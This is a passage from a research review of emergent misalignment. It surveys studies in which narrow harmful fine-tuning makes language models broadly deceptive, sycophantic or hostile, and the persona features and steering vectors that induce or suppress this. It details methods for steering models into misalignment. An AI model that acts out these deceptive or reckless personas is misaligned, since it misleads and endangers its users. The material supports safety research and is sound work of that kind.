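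A reader of Woodruff's post suggested that the examples may instead imply an edgy character who enjoys giving perverse answers. Such a character might name a widely mocked band to get a reaction, and invite Hitler to dinner for the same reason. The mildly worded versions are some evidence against this, because a provocateur would probably be less restrained. The reader proposed stronger tests, such as having the assistant sound embarrassed about its taste, or having the user ask for something that most people dislike. The second would give the assistant an innocent reason for its answer, as the educational request did in the code experiment.

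Another reader asked whether the model was becoming evil or just learning to express unpopular opinions. Most people reject both bad music and fraud, so a model that had learned to say what most people reject would look misaligned. Opinions that are unpopular but decent could help distinguish these explanations. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 argued that "follow your passion" is poor career advice. If a model trained on unpopular tastes started to recommend following one's passion, it would be moving away from good advice and not just from popular opinion.

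Woodruff started from tastes associated with misaligned models and had Claude generate more like them. These tastes might therefore identify a particular kind of character, as Hitler's favourite composer did, rather than represent bad taste in general. A dataset of unpopular preferences from surveys of people would be a better test.

### Warm and cold models

If emergent misalignment were a move along the social warmth axis, training a model to be cold should make it misaligned. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) comes closest to testing this. GPT-4o rewrote 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content the same but using more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings. The researchers fine-tuned five models on these warm versions, and three of the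 five on cold versions that were direct, concise and emotionally neutral.

Warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models' across tests of general knowledge, common misconceptions, disinformation and medicine, and 11.9 points higher when the user sounded sad. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Cold models did about as well as the originals or better.

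Warmth training had little effect on how often models refused harmful requests, and all but the smallest model kept their scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics. This is evidence against social warmth as the axis behind emergent misalignment, though it would be stronger if Ibrahim and colleagues had asked the cold models Betley and colleagues' questions. Their cold style was also neutral rather than hostile, so the experiment covers only part of the warmth scale.

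The results don't favour the moral or the evaluative axis either. Warmth is a good quality, so if training moved models along a general evaluative axis, warmer models should have become more accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth broadly enough to include trustworthiness, but the training made models less trustworthy about facts. They suggest that models learned a more specific pattern from human text, in which people who want to be kind soften hard truths and tell white lies. The inference account is consistent with this, because on that account one trait can make another less likely even when both are good.

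### Different data, different faults

If all these datasets moved models along one scale, they should produce the same mixture of faults in different amounts. Domingues and colleagues tested this by measuring eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy, hostility towards humanity and help with dangerous weapons. They excluded test questions about the subject of the training data.

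Their measure shows how much of the possible increase in a behaviour took place. If a model shows the behaviour at rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r*′ afterwards, the shift is

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

For example, a model that deceives in 60% of its answers before training and 77% afterwards has a shift of .17 / .40, or about .43. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model always shows the behaviour after training.

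Deception rose in every model, though barely in one, and it was the largest shift for 9 of the 13 datasets. In Gemma-4-31B it rose by .43, while no other behaviour rose by more than .07. Deception was already common before training, at 46% to 70%, which makes the shift look larger than the change in the raw rate. Other behaviours varied more across models; sycophancy, for example, changed by .005 in one and rose by .438 in another.

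Domingues and colleagues also compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. In 68% of these pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than .20. The largest difference within a pair was typically .28, about four times what chance variation in the test questions would produce. The eight questions were a good measure of how much a model had changed overall, but were less useful for identifying which faults it had acquired.

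Neither axis fully explains these profiles. They look more like Dimakis's findings about types of bad people, where both general badness and the particular type mattered. Six of the eight models changed by less than two percentage points on tests of science, arithmetic and following instructions, which somewhat supports the moral axis. However, the share of coherent answers fell in all eight, by as much as 27 points, and rambling answers suggest lower competence. Domingues and colleagues regard the drop as a side effect of fine-tuning, because it did not consistently accompany misalignment.

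### How misaligned models describe themselves

If training changes which character a model expresses, its descriptions of itself may change too. Vaugrante and colleagues asked their models to place themselves between opposites such as good and evil or honest and dishonest. They used four methods, including a direct choice, a numerical rating and an indirect test in which the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait. They averaged the results on a scale from 0 (the good end) to 1 (the bad end).

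The original models' self-ratings were close to 0 on every pair. The largest GPT-4.1 model's self-ratings were between .56 and .89 after training on wrong trivia, and between .33 and .66 after training on insecure code. Then training the models on correct answers or secure code brought their self-ratings back down. Across 15 original, misaligned and retrained models, self-rated harmfulness correlated .79 with the harmfulness of their answers.

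The two kinds of training produced different self-descriptions. The trivia model's worst rating was on helpful–unhelpful (.89) and its mildest was on good–evil (.56), close to the middle of the scale. The code model's worst rating was on good–evil (.66) and its mildest was on honest–dishonest (.33). The code model's ratings therefore lean towards the moral axis, while the trivia model's lean towards the evaluative one. Oddly, the code model rated itself as more evil than dishonest, even though it was trained to hide vulnerabilities.

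These ratings are weak evidence about character, especially for the trivia model. A model that has learned to answer questions wrongly may call itself unhelpful just because that is the wrong answer. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that self-ratings could be a learned response rather than the result of introspection. Asking the trivia model to describe a stranger whose good character is obvious would help show whether it is just giving wrong answers. If it calls the stranger unhelpful too, its low self-rating is little evidence of its character. The code models had a different problem, since they often answered with code or something else that didn't fit the question.

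## Internal features that carry a misaligned character

A misaligned model's activations are better evidence of its character than its self-descriptions, because researchers can alter the activations and see whether its other answers change. Several groups have found directions that make an ordinary model misaligned when added to its activations and reduce misalignment when removed. What these directions represent is less certain. Some respond to villains, as we would expect if they represented moral character, but others respond to sarcasm or scathing reviews.

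### Two ways to find a direction

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a paper from OpenAI, used a sparse autoencoder to look for traits without choosing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that breaks a model's activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction in the model's activation space. The paper's autoencoder had 2.1 million features and learned them from the base model underlying GPT-4o, the version before OpenAI turned it into an assistant.

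They then narrowed the features down:

1. They gave GPT-4o 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, before and after fine-tuning it on incorrect advice, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activity rose most.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o along each of these and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of its answers incoherent.
3. They steered the misaligned models the opposite way along these ten and found that misalignment fell.

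The steering matters because fine-tuning also changes many features that have no effect on misalignment.

In Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues started instead from named traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. They prompted a model to exhibit a trait and then to suppress it, and used the difference in activations to define a "persona vector" for the trait, as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains. Geng and colleagues found their trait directions in much the same way, but with fictional characters. The evil vector in *Persona vectors* became active before the model began its answer, so it could predict whether the answer would be evil. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues also found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait. They proposed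 checking training data against the vectors to catch suspicious datasets before training.

A persona vector is easier to interpret than a feature only because someone chose the trait beforehand. If steering a model along an "evil" vector makes it misaligned, a vector for "cynical" or "reckless" might do the same. OpenAI's method produced some unexpected results, which are less likely when the trait is chosen in advance.

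### Villains, sarcasm and bad reviews

OpenAI's researchers named the strongest of their ten features the "toxic persona". OpenAI's summary gives examples of the passages that activate it most. In one, two German airmen laugh about firing on a crowd. In another, a fan-fiction character schemes to trap Harry Potter into marriage. Steering GPT-4o along this feature made it answer like a comically evil character. Several of the other features have less to do with morality:

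| Feature | Text that activates it |
|---|---|
| Toxic persona | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships |
| Sarcastic advice | Satire that encourages reckless or unethical schemes |
| Sarcasm and satire | Sarcastic reported speech |
| "What not to do" | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |
| Understatement | Stories that play down how much something matters |
| Scathing review | Snarky reviews of entertainment and other experiences |

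The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while the sarcasm and satire feature caused factual errors. The toxic persona feature therefore behaves like a moral axis, since a general evaluative axis would have affected accuracy too.

The sarcastic features are harder to fit into the moral explanation. A sarcastic columnist may recommend robbing a bank because everyone knows it is a bad idea. A model that has learned to write this way would look misaligned without representing a wicked person. This resembles the suggestion that Woodruff's model had become an edgy character rather than an evil one. How sarcastic a model becomes also seems to depend on its training data. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had more active sarcasm features and gave more absurd answers, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate the understatement feature.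 The directions of the ten features were more similar to one another than those of random features, but they were not interchangeable.

Even so, the toxic persona was a good indicator of misalignment in general, and it separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. It also became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, while the model's misalignment score was still zero. Visible misalignment appeared only when bad answers made up 25% of the data for health advice and 75% for code. A model's character can therefore start to change well before a few dozen test questions reveal it.

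*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Harmful fine-tuning increased the activity of features for jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay. The researchers picked 126 features whose descriptions seemed relevant, and steering along 25 of them caused misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, was active on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Steering along it made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning.

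As a control, Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models along 50 features each, picked at random from those that fine-tuning had increased most. At the best strength for each feature, steering produced misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. A feature's meaning therefore affects how much misalignment steering along it causes, although most of the chosen features also had little effect.

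Other steering experiments suggest that bad character has separable parts. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) amplified features for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The model became far more exploitative, aggressive and callous in new scenarios, but not more deceptive. The effect was very large (*d* = 10.62), perhaps partly because a model's answers vary much less than people's. If a single moral axis controlled the model's conduct, amplifying these features so strongly should have affected its honesty too. Domingues and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning increased deception more often than any other fault, so these features are unlikely to account for emergent misalignment by themselves.

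### Reckless and cautious authors

OpenAI's researchers and Vetter and colleagues chose their features by looking at models that were already misaligned. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fixed the directions before any harmful fine-tuning. The model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 5,120 activations per layer.

Qwen first answered a question under neutral instructions. Nadaf then ran the same answer through the model twice, once with instructions describing the answer's author as someone who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance, and once with instructions describing someone who gives carefully cautious and helpful guidance. Because the answer was identical both times, any difference in the activations had to come from the instructions. Nadaf did this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four subjects: medicine, finance, sports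 and code.

For each subject, Nadaf found the four directions that best captured these differences. Together they span a subspace, which is like a plane through the origin but with four dimensions. If *θ*₁ to *θ*₄ are the angles between the best-matching directions in two such subspaces, their overlap is

(cos²*θ*₁ + cos²*θ*₂ + cos²*θ*₃ + cos²*θ*₄) / 4

The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random subspaces of this size would overlap by about 4 / 5,120, or .0008. The subspaces for the four subjects overlapped by .513 on average, 657 times as much. Qwen thus represents a reckless doctor and a reckless programmer in partly the same way, so a change in one representation could easily affect the other.

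Differences in writing style overlapped across subjects even more (.801), since formal prose has similar features whether it concerns medicine or code. But the directions for authors are mostly distinct from those for style. When Nadaf combined the four subjects into one shared subspace for authors and another for style, the two subspaces overlapped by only .182.

The contrast in the instructions limits what this can show about morality, because an adviser can be reckless but well-meaning, or cautious but selfish. The words "harmful" and "helpful" bring the contrast closer to good and evil, but they also describe how useful the advice is. The subspace may therefore mix ill will with carelessness and incompetence, all of which make someone a bad adviser. Comparing a malicious expert with a kind but incompetent amateur would help separate these traits.

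### Removing and adding the shared directions

Nadaf removed the directions by ablation. For activations *h* and four directions *u*₁ to *u*₄, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, this gives

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*₁)*u*₁ − (*h* · *u*₂)*u*₂ − (*h* · *u*₃)*u*₃ − (*h* · *u*₄)*u*₄

Nadaf did this at three layers throughout fine-tuning on narrow bad advice. The removal lowered the share of misaligned answers to broader questions from 27.7% to zero. It also made the answers more coherent, so it had not simply broken the model. Removing the same number of random directions at the same layers left the misalignment rate at 27.5%.

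Adding the directions to the original Qwen had the opposite effect. As Nadaf increased the dose, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers were coherent at every dose. A random vector of the same length caused no misalignment at any of these doses. The experiment involved no harmful training, so whatever produced the misaligned answers was already in the model.

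The random control is weaker for the removal experiment. It removed the same number of directions, but Qwen may use the author directions far more than random ones, in which case removing them would disturb the model more. Nadaf didn't run a control that allowed for this. In particular, the removal might have interfered with the model's general habits as an assistant, because the author directions overlapped with the direction that distinguishes the assistant from other characters (a cosine similarity of .565). Nadaf took out the overlap and repeated the experiment, and misalignment was still 0.0%.

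Removing the directions from an already misaligned model was much less effective. It eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment, while removing random directions eliminated none. The directions seem necessary for this misalignment to develop, but once it has developed, the model may be able to express it in other ways.

### Whether the bad lesson can stay narrow

The removal also prevented the model from learning to give bad advice, and its success at this narrow task fell from .90 to zero. Part of this fall is automatic, because Nadaf measured the narrow task and broad misalignment with the same alignment scores. Still, if the model never learned to give bad advice, it is not surprising that it didn't become broadly misaligned. Nadaf acknowledges that the removal may have taken away Qwen's ability to represent bad characters in general.

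Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, show that a model can learn the narrow lesson with much less of the broad effect. They identified features that cause misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then penalised the model during fine-tuning if those features became more active than in the original model. For a feature with activity *a* during training and *a*₀ in the original, training minimises

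task loss + *λ* × max(0, *a* − *a*₀)²

summed over the features, where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. A feature that stays below its original level costs nothing. Features that protect against misalignment get the reverse penalty, for becoming less active.

Across six kinds of bad advice and insecure code, a strong penalty reduced broad misalignment by 93% and performance on the narrow task by only about 4%. Because the narrow task was to give bad answers, the model still gave them in one subject while mostly behaving well elsewhere. A model can evidently learn one kind of misconduct without acquiring a bad character. This agrees with the Bayesian calculation, which included an assistant with a single odd habit as a possible character from the start.

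However, when training continued for much longer, misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers. Chen and colleagues met a similar problem when they penalised movement along a trait's vector. These results make it unlikely that only one small set of features can carry a misaligned character.

Steering a model away from a misaligned persona during fine-tuning can make it more misaligned. Nadaf cites an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in which such steering raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. The proposed explanation is that training compensates for the steering.

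### Insecure code in Nadaf's model

Nadaf also fine-tuned Qwen on Betley and colleagues' insecure code and on the educational version. In GPT-4o, only the insecure code had caused broad misalignment, but in Qwen, judges found more misaligned answers after training on the educational code (4.5% to 8.0%) than on the insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%).

A more sensitive measure gave some support to the original finding. Nadaf calculated how the first training step would change the relative probability of misaligned and aligned answers to unrelated questions. For 69% of 75 groups of questions, insecure code pushed Qwen towards the misaligned answers more than the same code with an educational purpose did. But the difference was only about 7% of the push that both versions shared. A first step on ordinary, harmless conversation pushed slightly harder in the same direction than insecure code.

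This doesn't refute the result in GPT-4o. Insecure code causes little misalignment in many open models, so the insecure and educational versions can't differ much there. But the educational control's result can't be assumed to hold for language models in general.

Nadaf also tested a natural prediction of the inference account, that bad advice in four subjects should be stronger evidence of a bad adviser than the same amount in one, because an adviser might be bad at only one subject. The measure based on probabilities showed the predicted effect, but it was small. In the judged answers, training on four subjects produced 26.9% misalignment, compared with an average of 15.4% for single subjects, but this difference was not statistically reliable. Training on harmless examples from four subjects produced 1.0%, so variety alone did not cause the misalignment.

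### An "evil" vector that reduces misalignment

In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues (2026) mapped directions for the Big Five, the dark triad and traits such as evil and sycophancy, and added a "Semantic Valence Vector" for how socially good or bad a trait is. Removing either the evil vector or the valence vector raised misalignment above 40%, while amplifying either one reduced it to below 3%. This at first seems backwards, whereas in Nadaf's experiments, removing the directions for reckless authors reduced misalignment and adding them increased it.

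The signs of both reported effects make sense if we treat the evil vector as a scale with two ends. The position of activations *h* on a vector *v* of length 1 is *h* · *v*. Suppose positive numbers mean evil and a fairly well-behaved model is at −2. Removing the vector sets the position to 0, which is closer to evil. If amplifying means multiplying the existing position, tripling it gives −6, which is further from evil. The vector would protect the model only because the model's position was already negative.

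But steering more often adds a fixed amount of a vector, whatever the model's current position. Adding 4 to a position of −2 gives +2, which should make the model worse. If Aneja and colleagues amplified the vectors this way, their evil vector must point towards good despite its name. In either case, the result is no reason to think that making models more evil makes them safer.

This account is also consistent with Nadaf's finding that removing the author directions from a misaligned model helped somewhat. The model's activations may have been on the reckless side of zero, so moving them to zero was an improvement. A direction shows which way is worse, but zero activation along it need not be the midpoint between good and evil. Researchers could compare the accounts by measuring where each model's activations fall relative to its averages when it plays a good character and when it plays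 an evil one.

The results don't distinguish a moral axis from a general evaluative one, since the evil and valence vectors had similar effects. Aneja and colleagues also found that the relations among personality directions stayed very stable after harmful fine-tuning, and that vectors from the original model still controlled misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This fits the third step of the explanation, in which training moves a model along an existing scale rather than building a new one.

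Models also seem to have features that mainly protect against misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* distinguishes these from the misaligned persona features that drive it. Several of the protective features concern answering questions or giving advice, and the strongest responds to explanatory and instructional text. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning weakened features for refusals, empathetic language and the assistant's identity. When they steered a misaligned Llama model towards a feature for statements about its role as an assistant, misalignment fell from 22.9% to 1.7%. In Gemma 2, steering towards a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced it from 27.5% to 1.3%.

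Politeness and explanation are hardly moral virtues. They may have their effect because developers train models to be polite, informative and harmless at the same time, so steering a model towards any part of this character could bring back the rest. If so, how far a model is from the trained assistant character may matter as much as how good or evil it is.

### Whether the directions come from pre-training

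The proposed explanation works only if models learn the moral scale from human text. Nadaf's experiments cannot establish this, because developers had already trained that version of Qwen to be a well-behaved assistant. Such training uses many examples of good and bad answers, so it could itself have created a direction that separates them.

OpenAI's features are better evidence that the misaligned character comes from pre-training, since the autoencoder learned them from the base model. OpenAI also took a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned it on wrong answers. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so safety training is not needed for the effect. But this version had still been trained as an assistant that answers every request.

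o3-mini also became misaligned during reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own answers and received only scores for them. It therefore had no examples from which to copy traces of a bad character, as a model might when fine-tuned on answers from another model told to answer badly. The scores contain too little information to describe such a character in any detail. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training draws on a representation the model already has.

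The most direct evidence comes from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), which looked for persona vectors, including those for evil and sycophancy, at different points in the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B. The vectors formed within the first 0.22% of pre-training, and these early versions could still steer the finished assistant. Training the model as an assistant can't have created them, because it hadn't started yet.

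A model at such an early stage has learned little about character, so its evil vector might start as something cruder and closer to a general evaluative axis, such as the difference between pleasant and unpleasant words. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the vectors kept changing in direction and meaning during the rest of pre-training, so a more specifically moral scale could develop later. They also found that different ways of eliciting a persona brought out different aspects of it. Comparing early and late vectors on honest but unpleasant people, and on charming but dishonest people, would show whether and when the model separates morality from pleasantness.

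Models don't seem to need stories about dangerous AI to learn a misaligned character, and text about human villains may be enough. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the model pretrained on text filtered to remove stories about dangerous AI gave answers as extreme as the other models' after harmful fine-tuning.

### From web pages to an assistant's answers

Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through their models to look for the kinds of text the features come from. They ranked the documents by how strongly each one activated 23 features that cause misalignment. Some features responded most strongly to fictional villains and accounts of domination or abuse, and others to irony, mockery and cynical criticism on almost any subject. Many of these documents were opinionated blog posts or descriptions of characters on fan sites.

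If these documents taught the models their misaligned personas, more of the same might bring those personas out. The researchers selected 1,000 documents for a feature, had a model write a matching user prompt for each, and fine-tuned on the results. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, and did this again with random documents. With the same learning rate, the percentages of misaligned answers (and incoherent ones, where reported) were:

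| Fine-tuning data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, cleaned up | 2.3% (73.3% incoherent) | 4.6% (32.1% incoherent) |
| New answers based on those documents | 6.3% (16.3% incoherent) | 10.4% (9.6% incoherent) |
| New answers based on random documents | 3.8% | 4.0% |

The human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but the contrast in the table is somewhat exaggerated because an incoherent answer cannot count as misaligned. Among Gemma 2's coherent answers, 8.6% were misaligned after training on human documents (2.3 / 26.7) and 7.5% after training on the new answers (6.3 / 83.7). The gentler training runs are a fairer comparison, and they show a small difference. With half as many documents and a tenth of the learning rate, training on human text left both models mostly coherent, with less than 1% of their answers misaligned. Training on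 the new answers at that learning rate produced 2.1% misaligned answers, with similar coherence.

Content also contributed, since answers based on villainous documents caused more misalignment than answers based on random ones, even when the villainous documents came from the other model's features.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant rather than teaching the model a new one. A villainous answer to a user's question is evidence about the assistant's character, whereas a page about a villain just adds one more to the many villains the model can already write about. *Persona Corruption and Role Miscasting* offers some support, since it found that narrow fine-tuning shifted the assistant more than other roles.

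The human documents also followed a user's question in these experiments, so a question alone is not enough to make the connection. The documents may have failed to make it because a blog post is a strange reply to a question, or because the phrasing of model-written text matters in some other way. Testing harmful answers written by people would distinguish these explanations. OpenAI's researchers similarly found that human-written data produced broad misalignment only when the model became slightly incoherent or started out slightly misaligned.

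Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent, more than it moves the model to a worse character. They measure this ability by having a model answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing various people. Such damage could explain the incoherence that often accompanies misalignment. It is harder to reconcile with Nadaf's injection experiment, where 45.4% of answers were misaligned and nearly all were coherent, and with the finding that 120 examples of secure code were enough to restore GPT-4o's alignment.

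The search through web documents cannot prove where the features came from, because Vetter and colleagues did not have the models' training data, and a document can activate a feature without having helped to create it. They could not afford to run a direct test, which would be to pre-train one model on text with villainous characters and another on text without them, then give both the same harmful fine-tuning.

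## Whether misaligned models share one direction

If narrow training moves a model along a moral scale it already has, models trained on different kinds of harmful data should change in much the same direction. Models trained on various kinds of bad advice do. But models trained on insecure code, the original example of emergent misalignment, seem to change in a different direction, and it is not clear why.

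### Models trained on bad advice

Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued for a common direction in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). To find each misaligned model's direction, they subtracted its average activations for aligned answers from its average for misaligned ones. Mingxuan Li and colleagues dispute their conclusion in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, but report that directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above .8, or angles of less than 37 degrees.

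In *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* (2025), Arturi and colleagues compared the models' weights, the numerical settings that fine-tuning adjusts. They report that fine-tuning on different harmful tasks changed the weights in similar ways. Blending the weights of models trained on different tasks produced models that were still coherent and broadly misaligned.

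Two models could have similar directions and still use different components to produce misaligned answers. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They then copied the output of one head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards misalignment.

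Of the 368 heads they tested, three were among the top five for all three models. With random top fives, the expected number of heads common to all three would be 368 × (5/368)³, or about .0009. Haseeb and Tahir next gave each fine-tuned model's top five heads their original outputs while it answered nine questions, 16 times each. The percentages of misaligned answers were:

| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
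|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Replacing one model's outputs at these heads with another's preserved 59% to 119% of the heads' effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers.

This is good evidence that the three models became misaligned in a similar way, but the experiment made similarity likely. All three began as the same model and had almost the same training. Haseeb and Tahir also used the same pairs of answers, which the medical model wrote, to define misalignment in all three. Most importantly, all three datasets consist of reckless advice to someone who asked for help. A shared representation of a reckless adviser would explain the results just as well as a shared representation of a bad person.

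### Models trained on insecure code

Li and colleagues compared directions from a wider range of training data. They used the insecure code, bad medical and financial advice, and Woodruff's unpopular tastes in music and art. They also rewrote some of the advice and tastes as code. For example, instead of telling the user that it likes out-of-tune recorder solos, the assistant writes a function that returns this preference. The average cosine similarities across layers were:

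| Model | Training data compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | .77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | .18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | .80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | .46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −.12 |

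The .80 is as much of a problem for the moral explanation as the −.04. Bad medical advice can injure someone, while liking recorder solos harms nobody, yet their directions were closer than those for medical advice and the same advice written as code. Unpopular tastes also cause some misalignment (5.88% of coherent answers in an experiment in *Position* (2026)), but their similarity to bad medical advice could come from a general evaluative axis, or just from the format of a conversation.

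The directions also had different effects. Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time after training on bad medical advice. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. Li and colleagues conclude that a common direction may not exist across all kinds of training data.

However, a common scale could still be part of both directions. Haseeb and Tahir warn that the difference between misaligned and aligned answers may include differences in style or content. Suppose that *m* points towards misalignment and *s* towards conversational prose, and that they have a length of 1 and are at right angles. If the medical direction is *m* + *s* and the code direction is *m* − *s*, their dot product is

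(*m* + *s*) · (*m* − *s*) = 1 − 1 = 0

The two directions are then unrelated by cosine similarity, although *m* contributes as much to each of them as *s* does.

In the same example, removing the code direction can make the medical model more misaligned, even though that direction points partly towards misalignment. Suppose the model's activations are at 1 along *m* and 3 along *s*. Their component along the code direction is negative, since 1 − 3 = −2. Removing the direction sets that component to zero, which moves the activations to 2 along *m* and 2 along *s*. Something similar may explain why removing the "evil" vector made Aneja and colleagues' models worse.

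These numbers are invented, and Li and colleagues' directions may have nothing in common. Researchers could test this by extracting both directions from answers in the same format and comparing them again. Nadaf found that, even before harmful training, Qwen represents people who write code recklessly and people who write medical advice recklessly in partly the same way, which gives some reason to expect that the directions share a component.

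*Follow the Gradient*, by Reddy and colleagues, also links insecure code to broad misalignment, using the training examples themselves. The study calculated gradients, which describe how training on an example would change a model's weights, for 6,000 insecure programs, 6,000 similar secure ones and misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. In a Mistral model already fine-tuned on insecure code, the gradient of a random insecure program was closer to those of the misaligned answers than the gradient of a random secure program was 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Insecure code and misaligned answers therefore push these models in related directions, but both models were already misaligned, so the fine-tuning itself could have created some of the connection.

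### Content and format

Li and colleagues also tested how much format affects misalignment. They rewrote medical advice and unpopular tastes as code, and insecure code as advice, while trying to keep the content the same. The code format caused less misalignment, and changing the format reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

This result is easier to explain if each example is evidence about a character. It should not have happened if an example's effect depended only on how good or bad its content was. Someone who tells a worried patient something false is addressing that person, while a function that returns the same falsehood may just be badly written. The rewriting could also change the evidence. In one example of insecure code rewritten as advice, the assistant adds that fixing the flaw would be "unnecessary fussiness". The original code had no such reassurance, so the new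 version makes the assistant look more dishonest or more careless.

Other superficial features of the data, such as answer length, also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but most of this effect came from differences in answer length. After making the lengths similar, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. They also found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment. A direction that separates a misaligned model from an aligned one may therefore partly represent length or format, so studies of convergence should control for both.

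### Distance from the training data

In a further test, Li and colleagues tried to predict where misalignment would appear before it did. They chose 822 prompts from real conversations with chatbots that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. They recorded the original model's activations for each prompt and for the prompts in the training data. The distance of a prompt from the training data was then

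distance = 1 − cosine similarity to the average training prompt

GPT-5.4 rated how evil the fine-tuned models' answers were on a scale from 0 to 100. The models gave less evil answers to prompts that were further from the training data. The correlation between distance and rating averaged −.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, but was only −.07 for the original models.

The −.73 describes groups of prompts rather than individual ones. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20 and used each group's average score. This removes most of the variation that has nothing to do with distance, just as averaging many acts removes the effects of a person's mood. If single prompts correlate at *r*, and everything else that affects the scores is independent, groups of *k* prompts correlate at about

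*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*²)

With *k* = 20, an *r* of −.23 would be enough to give −.73. Distance could therefore predict the general trend well while explaining only about 5% of the differences between individual answers. Li and colleagues also reported the correlation from the layer where it was strongest, although they found the same trend in many other layers.

Part of the trend may also come from how open-ended the prompts were. An open-ended request, such as one for advice, gives a model more room to be evil than a translation request does. For the medical, financial and sports data, the more open-ended prompts were also closer to the training data. This was not true for insecure code, so open-endedness can't explain the trend there.

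Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, predicted alignment scores for individual questions with a more flexible method, using many random directions instead of one distance. Activations from before the harmful training predicted between 20% and 50% of the variance in scores after it. Different training data still produced different patterns across the questions, so the original model alone does not determine which questions get misaligned answers.

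However, small changes to a question can strongly affect whether a model expresses whatever character it has acquired. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens (words or parts of words) to the end of Betley and colleagues' eight questions, the spread in evil scores for the same question averaged 51 to 74 points in four models. Distance from the training data hardly predicted these differences, but a direction fitted to each model's earlier evil scores predicted them better, with correlations of .53 to .75.

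### Models instructed to be evil

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is not simply a switch to an evil persona. To test this, they instructed the original models to be evil, or showed them eight evil answers as examples, without any training. They compared these models with ones fine-tuned on insecure code, using 2,000 prompts that they had not selected for how easily a model could answer them in an evil way. The correlations between a prompt's distance from the insecure-code data and the evil scores were:

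| Model | Fine-tuned | Instructed to be evil | Shown evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −.86 | −.08 | .23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −.64 | −.28 | −.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −.65 | −.66 | .77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −.84 | .69 | .72 |
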